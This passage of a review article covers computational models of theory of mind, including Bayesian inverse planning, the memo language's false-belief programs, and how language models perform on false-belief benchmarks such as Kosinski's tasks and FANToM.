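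Sixteen participants watched 73 such animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first thought was in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only the path of someone looking for his favourite of three food carts, and had to infer each cart's location. The participants knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. Suppose he sees the cart in the north, goes to look in the west, and returns to the north to eat. The northern cart must be B, because he would have stayed if it were A and open, and he would not have settled for C without checking the east. The western cart must be A, and it must be closed.

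Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent already knows where everything is, and so had no separate beliefs. Another assumed that walking costs nothing. The last did no planning at all and linked movements directly to ratings, for example by treating a move towards a spot as a sign that the agent expected something good there. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

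| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No separate beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model without beliefs was bound to fail on the belief ratings, so its weaker fit to the desire ratings is more informative. A student who already knew the Lebanese truck was behind the building would have no reason to go there and come back, so a model that can't represent his mistake can't easily infer what he wanted.

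The movement cues, however, predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model did. Fitting ten weights to the ratings helped the cues' predictions, which fell mostly into two clusters. Even so, the belief ratings in the first experiment can't by themselves show that people reason about plans. The second experiment is better evidence, since the cues did much worse there even with 48 fitted weights.

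The 73 scenes also fall into only seven types. Within a type, the full model did not predict which scenes would get higher desire ratings, though it did somewhat better on belief ratings. Because the student was a triangle on a screen, it had no real beliefs for the model to get right or wrong. The correlations therefore measure how well the model matches human observers, not how often it would be right about a real person.

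### What a program needs for false beliefs

The food-truck program mixes rules about belief and planning with code about walls, walking distances and parking spots. A program about chess players would need different code, although people presumably use the same theory of mind for both. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, September 2026) proposed that a theory of mind is like a small programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation is like writing a program in it. Its example is memo, a working language designed for building models of this kind andr­eported in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

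Memo has statements for what agents do and what goes on in their minds. An agent "chooses" an option with some probability and "knows" a fact it has access to. The programmer uses "thinks" to put a whole model of the situation inside an agent's head, and "observes" to have the agent update that model by Bayes' rule. The apple example takes two steps in memo. The observer first "thinks" that the agent "chooses" a box according to its belief, and then "observes" which box the agent opens.

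Chandra and colleagues illustrate false belief with a candy box that actually contains a pencil, and ask what a friend who hasn't looked inside will say is in it. A program for Maxi's chocolate has the same form:

```
kitchen: given(place, such_that=(place == {Green}))
maxi: thinks[
    kitchen: given(place', such_that=(place' == {Blue}))
]
maxi: chooses(search, to_maximize=Pr[search == kitchen.place'])
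```

The first line puts the chocolate in the green cupboard. The "thinks" block creates a second variable, marked with a prime, for where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. The last line uses this second variable to make him search where he is most likely to find the chocolate, so he goes to the blue cupboard.

The researchers then describe a reduced language, memo-junior, which lacks "thinks" and "observes" but keeps everything else. The nearest a programmer can get to Maxi's story is this:

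```
kitchen: given(place, such_that=(place == {Green}))
maxi: knows(kitchen.place)
maxi: chooses(search, to_maximize=Pr[search == kitchen.place])
```

There is now only one variable for the chocolate's place, and "knows" gives Maxi its value, so he goes to the green cupboard, as most three-year-olds predict. Representing his false belief requires a statement that can contain other statements, so that a program can hold a second version of the situation and use it to predict what Maxi does. In memo's grammar, "thinks" is the only statement of this kind. Its blocks can be nested, which also allows beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Without "thinks", a program also can't represent a belief that is true by luck, because "knows" always gives the agent the actual fact.

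Memo-junior can still represent people who want different things. In one experiment, an adult showed disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli, and young children gave her the broccoli even though they preferred the crackers. A memo-junior program reproduces their choice, which fits the finding that children understand differing desires before they understand false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they can't represent false beliefs. That assumption is open to dispute, given Bloom and German's criticism of the task.

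The "thinks" statement can express a false belief, but in the program above, the programmer still had to write in Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. Bolander found the same shortcut in the first logical version of the Sally-Anne story, where somebody had drawn the arrow in advance. A fuller program would derive Maxi's belief from what he saw.

The memo compiler catches one common mistake about who knows what. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. If a programmer writes that Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali is in, the compiler reports an error, because Zoe doesn't know where he is. The same mistake in WebPPL, a more general probabilistic language, produces a program that runs normally and predicts that they will almost certainly meet.

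A program can also learn from data to represent beliefs. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Noah Goodman and others that starts with a network of four variables, in which agents act on the true state of the world. After enough observations of behaviour, it switches to a network with a fifth variable, a belief that depends on what the agent has seen. The model switched because of the data, but researchers had supplied the candidate networks.

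### If people aren't rational

Inverse planning assumes that people choose actions that roughly make sense given their beliefs and goals. If someone knows that the apple is in B but opens A by mistake, an observer using the method will tend to infer that the person falsely believes the apple is in A. The method still needs the assumption. As *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) points out, an infinite number of mental states could explain any behaviour, and assuming rationality lets an observer choose among them.

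The usual reply is to allow for random errors, as the *β* in the planner does, which makes the observer more cautious. If the agent in the first apple example opened the wrong box 30% of the time instead of 10%, seeing it open A would raise the probability of the belief only to 0.5. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore model agents who confuse their goal with a similar one, plan with limited resources, or do something other than what they intended. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) found that perfect inverse planning differs from human judgement when there are many ways to reach a goal. Their model, which assumes that people prefer predictable plans, matched human judgements better.

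Both of these models infer goals. Inferring beliefs is harder, because each kind of mistake added to the model is another possible explanation for an action that would otherwise point to a false belief. An observer may need to see several actions to tell a poor planner from a misinformed one.

Baker and colleagues reply differently. They suggest that people may plan efficiently when walking to get food, and that observers may expect people to be rational even when they plan badly. On this view, experiments on human irrationality are striking because they violate that expectation. This is a reasonable defence of inverse planning as a theory of how people judge each other. But inverse planning is less useful to a robot that needs to know what its colleague actually believes, since the robot would share the observers' errors. The reported fit also covers only favourable cases, because the researchers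 left out five of the 78 scenes they produced for the first experiment, which were inconsistent with a rational agent.

### Too many hypotheses

The program has to consider every combination of belief, goal and state of the world, and solve a planning problem for each. In the second food-cart experiment, three carts could be arranged in six ways, and two of them could be open or closed, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 possible worlds. With five carts, four of which could be open or closed, there would be 120 × 16 = 1,920. The number of possible beliefs grows even faster, since a belief assigns a probability to each world. Finding the best plan in a partially observable decision process is also intractable in general. Adding agents who reason about each other's beliefs makes the problem PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as the belief problem that van de Pol and colleagues studied.

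Approximate planners, which Baker and colleagues used in both experiments, help, and some can handle problems with millions of states. Baker and colleagues also suggested, but had not tested, that an observer could estimate the agent's desires first and then use these to estimate its beliefs, which would avoid considering every combination at once. Memo evaluates many hypotheses in parallel on graphics processors, and its project page reports speedups of 3,000 times or more. This makes much larger models practical, but the number of hypotheses still grows just as fast. Going from three food carts to seven would multiply the number of worlds by more than 13,000. A programmer can save more computation by modelling only what the situation requires, such as one level of belief instead of three, and memo makes this easy.

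### Who chooses the variables

That advantage depends on someone knowing which possibilities the model must include. Researchers specified which food trucks exist and where they can park, so the food-truck model can infer that the student expected to find the Mexican truck. It cannot infer that he went behind the building to make a phone call, because the researchers did not include that possibility.

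Baker and colleagues' 2009 experiments show how much these choices matter. In one, people watched an agent move through a maze, sometimes passing through the same intermediate point on several trips, and predicted its route from a new starting place. A model that allowed for a stop along the way matched their predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.96. A model with only a final destination had a correlation of −0.03 because it always predicted the most direct route. But in the other two experiments, the best model was one in which the agent could change its mind about the destination.

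The researchers chose between models by calculating which one made all the paths in an experiment most probable. In all three experiments, this method picked the model that best matched people's judgements. However, it can only choose among models that somebody has already written. Memo addresses a different part of the problem by building the general rules about minds into the programming language, so that a programmer has to supply only the facts about trucks and walls. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) go further and use a language model to propose the hypotheses.

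## Language models on written false-belief tests

A language model can answer a false-belief question without running a planner in reverse or following a programmed rule about who sees what. Early models could not do this reliably, but recent ones nearly always answer correctly on the standard Sally-Anne story. Researchers now mostly debate why these models succeed.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tested 11 models on 40 new false-belief tasks. He revised the study several times before it appeared in PNAS in 2024.

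Half of the tasks resemble Maxi's story. In the other half, a container has the wrong label. One of these describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag, and she reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag ("popcorn") and another in which she phones a friend, without having looked inside, to say what she has found ("chocolate").

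Each task also has three true-belief controls. In the popcorn task, Sam looks into the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes it. In tasks like Maxi's, the main character watches the move, hears about it afterwards, or comes back after the other person has returned the object to its old place. Kosinski also swapped the two key words in all four stories, so that the bag held chocolate and the label read "popcorn". Each task therefore has eight stories with two sentences to complete in each, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly. A model that picked at random between the two words would solve about one task in 65,000.

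The older and smaller models solved none of the tasks. Two 2022 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003, solved 5% and 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, doing better on tasks with mislabelled containers (90%) than on those with moved objects (60%).

Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with those of six-year-olds in the studies pooled by Wellman and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the children did not have to get 16 answers right to earn a point, as GPT-4 did. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to complete about 98% of the sentences correctly to solve 75% of the tasks. Errors within a task are probably correlated, so GPT-4's accuracy per sentence may have been lower, but it was still scored much more strictly than the children.

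He also gave GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. In one of them, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave "basket" a probability of about 100% as the place where John would look, and this did not change when Mark moved the cat. Its answer about where the cat really was changed from the basket to the box. In the behavioural sense, GPT-4 kept separate records of where John believed the cat was and where it really was.

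The controls greatly lowered the scores of older models. Davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in an early version of the study. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories to remove unintended clues, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes.

Kosinski suggests that models may have acquired the ability as a by-product of learning to predict text. Text often describes people with different beliefs, so a model that tracks those beliefs should predict it better. He accepts that models probably got some answers by recalling similar stories or using patterns in the wording, but thinks neither explains how one model could give the right pattern of answers across eight closely matched stories. He also points out that scores on the two kinds of task were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), as one would expect if both relied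 on a single ability. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and newer and larger models did better at nearly everything, so almost any two language tests would have correlated strongly across them.

### Alterations that change the right answer

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the first version within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered two of Kosinski's tasks in small ways that should have changed the answer. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn regardless of the label. GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had misled her. Ullman concluded that the model was probably not using theory of mind.

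Kosinski answered that eight hand-picked failures, all by davinci-003, can't be used to estimate how often a model fails, and that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. He also argued that a model might fail the transparent-bag task because it doesn't understand transparency. He compared the model to poor children who once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was.

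In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out which missing step caused the error. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann's (2026) account of the study in *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of the errors disappeared once the story spelled out such implications.

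This only partly defends the models. In Bolander's logic, the programmer had to state who sees whom, and the program then worked out the beliefs. Pi and colleagues supplied the same information when they spelled out what Sam could see. A model that succeeds only with this help may be able to keep a separate record of Sam's beliefs, but it can't work out what belongs in that record. In ordinary life nobody spells out what each person can see, so working it out matters as much as keeping the record.

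Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed a rival explanation for Kosinski's results in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter published in PNAS in July 2025. They suggested that developers had trained or engineered the newer models to solve such tasks, because they saw a sudden jump in the scores where Kosinski had described gradual progress. A model trained on the tasks would infer a false belief wherever a story had the familiar pattern, so they suggested the transparent container as a test.

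The transparency test is a good way to check whether a model applies the false-belief pattern too widely, but it doesn't do much to explain why. A model that had met many false-belief stories in ordinary pretraining would make the same mistake as one trained on them deliberately, and so would a model that didn't understand transparency. Pang and colleagues' other suggestion, to use stories built on a radically different pattern from the published ones, is more useful, since new names and objects in the old pattern do little to rule out pattern matching. They argue that success on isolated tasks is too little evidence that language models have a theory of mind, but they don't claim that the models cannot have one.

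Ullman wrote his alterations by hand. ExploreToM, a system from 2024, automatically builds stories from simple actions and searches for ones that a given model gets wrong. It tracks what each character believes so that it has the right answers. On the stories it found, the accuracy of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, was as low as 9%. Because the search selects for failure, this figure is closer to a worst case than an average. But it does show that GPT-4o had no reliable general procedure for such stories, because the search would find no failures in a system that had one, such as Bolander's.

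In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) called the evidence mixed and noted that more tests had not brought agreement.

### Models that reason before they answer

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave four such models a set of psychological tests. They also tested one of the four, Claude, with reasoning turned off.

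Every model answered the first-order Sally-Anne questions correctly, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. The researchers then wrote 14 new items on the same principles as Ullman's alterations, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. Each item was worth one point, with half a point for an answer that was nearly correct or that the model corrected when asked to explain it.

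| Model | Moved object in a transparent container (2 items) | Moved object on top of a container (2 items) | Other alterations (10 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In another alteration, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label "would override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

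Nearly all the remaining failures were on stories in which the object stays in plain view. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu should see the flower when he comes back, but Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and predicted that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people notice the difference by picturing the scene, while a language model has to use several steps of inference instead. That is plausible, but they give no human scores for these items, and some people might also answer "the chest" if they read quickly. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones released since then may no longer make this mistake.

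De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to robustness. They argue that the models could already solve such problems, and that training in reasoning made them less likely to err on an unusual story. They rely partly on research in other domains, which found that this training makes models quicker to find answers they could already reach with enough attempts. Claude's correction about the shoe box fits this account. But Claude without reasoning has still had extensive post-training, so the comparison does not show what the underlying pretrained model could do. De Haan and colleagues say that settling the question would require sampling many answers from a reasoning model and from the model it was built on, to see whether the second ever gets the right answer.

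They also looked at another group's published results on a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, with separate scores for false and true beliefs.

| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
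| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64 |

When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score rose on the false-belief stories and fell by almost exactly as much on the true-belief ones, so its average did not change. It came closer to answering as if the character were always wrong. Longer reasoning does not affect every model this way. OpenAI's larger o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs when it reasoned for longer and stayed above 95% on false ones. The o3-mini result is the clearest example of why a false-belief score means little without the true-belief control, because the false-belief score alone would suggest that the model had mastered the task.

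### Forty-one open models

Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their models' weights, and they withdraw old models, so other researchers often can't repeat a result. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, therefore tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download. They used the balanced set of 192 stories described earlier. They also had answers from 613 people, who had each read one of the stories.

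Like Kouwenhoven's group, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the old and the new place as the next word. They subtracted the log probability of the new place from that of the old, so a positive difference means that the model prefers the old place. A model is *sensitive* if the difference shifts reliably towards the new place when the character sees the move. It is *accurate* if the difference is positive when the character's belief is false and negative when it is true.

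A model can be sensitive without being accurate. Suppose it gives the old place 90% of the probability when Maxi misses the move and 70% when he watches it. Its prediction shifts in the right direction depending on what Maxi saw. But it still gives the old place the higher probability in both stories, so it gets the true-belief story wrong.

Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive. The best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across all the models was 56.4%, not far above chance. Models with ten times as many weights scored about eight percentage points higher on average. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a clear difference. In a supplementary test, all seven larger models, most with about 70 billion weights, were sensitive, but the best scored only 73.4%.

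Trott and colleagues asked how much of people's ability could come from exposure to language alone. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* treats a language model's word probabilities as a summary of the regularities in text. If those probabilities fully predicted people's answers, language alone might be enough to learn the ability. If knowing whether the character saw the move improved the prediction, people would seem to draw on something else, such as social experience or an innate capacity.

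For all 41 models, knowing what the character saw improved the prediction by a wide margin. However, this result reflects only the regularities that these models had extracted. A better model might extract more from the same text, and Trott and colleagues left out the strongest closed models because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they were trained. On the other hand, the models they tested were trained on far more text than any person ever reads and still did worse than people.

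### The word "thinks"

Half of the 192 stories end with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the…", and half with one such as "John looks for the book in the…". The correct answer is the same for both, but models are more likely to name the book's original location when the sentence uses "thinks". This raises their accuracy when John didn't see the book being moved and lowers it when he did.

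Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same effect in their 17 models, and it explains why larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of pretraining.

| Story and ending | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
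| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, action verb | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

When the prompt used an action verb, the 7-billion-parameter model named the object's current location almost every time, regardless of what the character had seen, much as three-year-olds do. When the prompt used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the old location in 94% of the false-belief stories and 81% of the true-belief ones, so it would have appeared to outperform people if tested only on false-belief stories.

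We can partly separate the bias from the tracking by measuring how much more often a model names the old place when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. A fixed preference for either place gives zero, and perfect tracking gives 100 percentage points. With action verbs, the difference is 2, 4, 44 and 58 points, from the smallest model to the largest. With "thinks", it is 4, 25, 13 and 33 points. So the larger models did follow what the character had seen, and the two largest followed it better with action verbs.

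The most likely explanation is how people use the word "thinks". If I know that the chocolate is in the green cupboard, and that Maxi knows it too, I will say that he *knows* it is there. I say that he *thinks* it is there when I am unsure or when he is wrong. Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb, because saying "Maxi thinks it is there" doesn't commit the speaker to the belief being true. A model trained on a lot of text could learn that "thinks" often introduces a false belief, and then predict one even when the story rules it out.

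People show the same bias, with a strength near the middle of the range for the 41 models. Trott and colleagues noticed it first in GPT-3, then looked for it in their human participants' answers. Exposure to language could therefore account for this bias in people, but not for the whole effect of what the character saw, which was much larger in people than in any model.

Post-training changes the bias only somewhat. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, training on instructions weakened the bias, while training in reasoning strengthened it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which followed models through training, found that the pattern did not change in post-training. It also found a similar effect when the question concerned the character who had moved the object and so could not be mistaken about its location.

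Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the word "thinks" causes the shift by using steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it processes a text. They took pairs of stories that differed only in whether the last sentence used "thinks" or an action verb, recorded the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct at the last word, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction that represents the presence of "thinks". They computed the direction from 11 of the 12 scenarios and tested it on the one left out, so that it could not contain details of the test story. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12.

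| Story and ending | Adding the direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| True belief, action verb | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | little effect | accuracy rises |

Adding the direction to an action-verb story has much the same effect as writing "thinks" in it. But adding it to a false-belief story that already contains "thinks" unexpectedly hurts performance. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the addition was redundant there and disrupted the model.

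The steering result is causal evidence about the effect of the word "thinks". The direction makes the model more likely to name the old place whether or not the character saw the move, so it cannot be the model's record of what the character believes. This effect is consistent with the model having learned to expect beliefs and facts to differ. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack any real ability to reason about beliefs, since that ability could exist alongside the expectation, and each could help or hinder the other. They tested steering on only one model and compared "thinks" with only one kind of alternative.

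### Stories the models may have read

Published tests soon end up in training data. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) used many established tests, and GPT-4 matched people on the false-belief items. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, critics objected that GPT-4 had probably been trained on much of that material. When another group wrote a set of tests from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

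In response to the concern that the models had seen his stories in training, Kosinski says that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and that the models he tested were trained on data collected before September 2021. He revised the stories in 2023 and they are now public, so this defence does not cover later models.

With an open model, researchers can check whether the training data contains the test stories, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for OLMo 2. Many developers use Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Its index had seven entries for the archive pages that hold the 192 stories, but the crawler had saved the text of each page without loading the stories.

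Such a search can't rule out that a model is familiar with the form of the test, which Claude recognised even in a story where it did not apply. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose training a model on text with all false-belief test stories removed. This would be expensive, but it would show whether a model needs such examples or can learn from ordinary writing about people who are wrong.

A model that has not memorised the tests may still pass them without using any mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that one model's answers relied on components that detect when any representation, such as an outdated photograph, no longer matches the world. Bloom and German raised the same possibility about children. Answers to questions about beliefs can't show whether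 children or models use a mechanism specific to minds.

### People as the yardstick

The people in these studies answered incorrectly about one time in six, so a model that scores 83% does about as well as they did, and one that scored 100% would not be behaving like a person. Adults also seem to do slightly worse on true-belief stories than on false-belief ones, although the gap is much wider in models.

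A model and a person can get the same total score but miss different stories, so it helps to compare errors story by story as well as overall scores. In Trott and colleagues' sample, larger models matched people's pattern of answers more closely, but even the best accounted for only 26% of the variation between stories. Many other tests don't allow this comparison because the researchers had no human scores or took them from earlier experiments with different stories.

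### Reading probabilities or asking questions

Trott's and Kouwenhoven's groups measured the probability of the next word, while de Haan and colleagues asked questions and graded the replies. Measuring probabilities does not require judging whether a reply is correct, works on models not trained for conversation, and detects shifts too small to change the answer. But it compares only two words, even if the model would have written something else.

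Post-training prepares chatbots to answer questions, so they might do better when the test is posed as one. Trott and colleagues posed it that way to their 21 instruction-trained models. The average score rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve, so the test's format does not explain why these models fell short of people.

How a test collects the answer matters more for reasoning models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues read the first word after the unfinished sentence, so the model cannot write out any reasoning first. Their finding that reasoning training strengthens the "thinks" bias therefore applies to reasoning models that answer at once, which is not how people normally use them. De Haan and colleagues report high scores from models that could first list who was in the room and what each person saw. Some of the tracking then happens in the text the model writes, which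 becomes part of its input as it continues.

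## Whether models' answers are consistent and guide predictions and actions

Suppose a language model correctly answers that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the blue cupboard. If it used a stored record of Maxi's belief, it should also answer that he doesn't know the chocolate was moved, that he will be surprised when he opens the cupboard, and that he would send a hungry friend to the same place. In dynamic epistemic logic, a program derives all these answers from the same arrows, so they are consistent with one another. A model that has only learned which word tends to follow "Maxi will look in the" could get the first answer right and the others wrong.

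One right answer is weak evidence of a stored belief. Right answers to several differently worded questions are better evidence, because a shortcut that works for one wording often fails for another. Consistency is also separate from accuracy. If a system wrongly stored "green" as Maxi's belief, its answers would all be wrong but would agree with each other, while a system with no record of his belief might get most of the questions right and still contradict itself.

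### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built a test on this idea out of 256 invented conversations. A few people make small talk, someone leaves, and the others carry on without them. In one conversation, Kailey is getting coffee when Linda mentions that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the conversation and then answers questions about what Kailey missed:

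- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model lists the people, then answers yes or no for each one.
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? Again the model gives a list, then answers yes or no for each person.

Every answer depends on who was there when Linda spoke. The researchers also made the wrong answers about beliefs share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so a model that picks the answer with the most familiar wording will choose wrongly.

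A model earns credit for a set of questions on the "all questions right" score only if it answers all of them correctly, not counting the one it answers in its own words. In 2023, GPT-4 had the highest score of any model without extra prompting, at 12.3%, compared with 87.5% for people.

| | Belief, two options (%) | Who could answer, list (%) | Who knows the fact, list (%) | All questions right (%) |
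|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on similar questions | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

Any system that makes mistakes will score lower when every answer in a set must be right, so the size of the drop matters. If people's mistakes on the three questions had been unrelated, they would have got everything right about 77% of the time. They managed 87.5%, only just below their lowest score on a single question. Their mistakes mostly fell in the same sets, as one would expect if each person worked out once who had heard what. For GPT-4, unrelated mistakes across the three topics would have given about 6%, and perfectly overlapping ones about 29%. It scored 12.3%, which is closer to the figure for unrelated mistakes.

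The researchers trained Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, on conversations about other topics, with the right answers supplied. It then matched people on the two-option question but answered every question correctly in only about half of the sets. Training improved its answers to each form of question more than it improved the consistency between them.

When models listed who knew something, they more often included a person who had missed it than left out a person who had heard it. Thinking step by step reduced wrong inclusions but, for most models, increased wrong omissions. Similarly, when OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose on questions about false beliefs but fell by as much on questions about true ones.

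In a 2026 rerun, current models answered 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in 67.4% of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. These scores are much higher than those of earlier models but still below people's. The newer models still do better at choosing between two options than at listing who knows something.

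Some of the improvement may come from a change in grading. The original graders were simple programs that searched for expected words or measured how similar two sentences were, so they could mark a good answer wrong because of its phrasing. The rerun used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the grader. Regrading GPT-4's old answers with it would show how much the change of grader matters. If the newer models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's 26.6% is a fairer baseline than its 12.3%.

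The human score is uncertain too. It comes from 11 students who answered 32 sets between them, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer questions to get right than the models, because Kim and colleagues considered it redundant to ask them the yes/no versions.

Some of the models' remaining errors are clear mistakes, but others are disputable. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, wrongly assumed that Nathaniel knew about Josue's time volunteering in Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined the conversation only after Josue had described it. In one disputable case, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and announces that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. The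 model's answer, that Collin believes she does know, is at least as good, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

Kim and colleagues had already removed about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous after human checks, but this one remained. A single wrong answer in the key makes a model fail the whole set, so such errors lower the strict score more than the score on any one question. They also make it harder to tell an inconsistent model from one that has consistently understood the conversation differently.

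### The same problem in two settings

A model can also be inconsistent between stories, if it solves a problem in one setting and not in another. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, start from the idea that a theory of mind is a theory, a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They argue that it should therefore meet three criteria:

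- *Coherence*: it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
- *Abstractness*: it works the same way whatever the story is about.
- *Consistency*: the model that predicts actions from mental states also infers mental states from actions.

The Yale researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in two small worlds. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either one, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes either both fruits or only one. It makes sense for him to open the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better.

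In the other world, he is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he can't see both. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. The earlier film corresponds to the nearby box, the later film to the basket, and the genres to the fruits, so every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability it gave each choice. Its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of a rational person who considers beliefs, desires and costs, and less well with versions that left one of these out. This is some evidence of coherence, although the fruit problem is easy because opening the box is the right prediction in 85% of cases.

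To test abstractness, they compared GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

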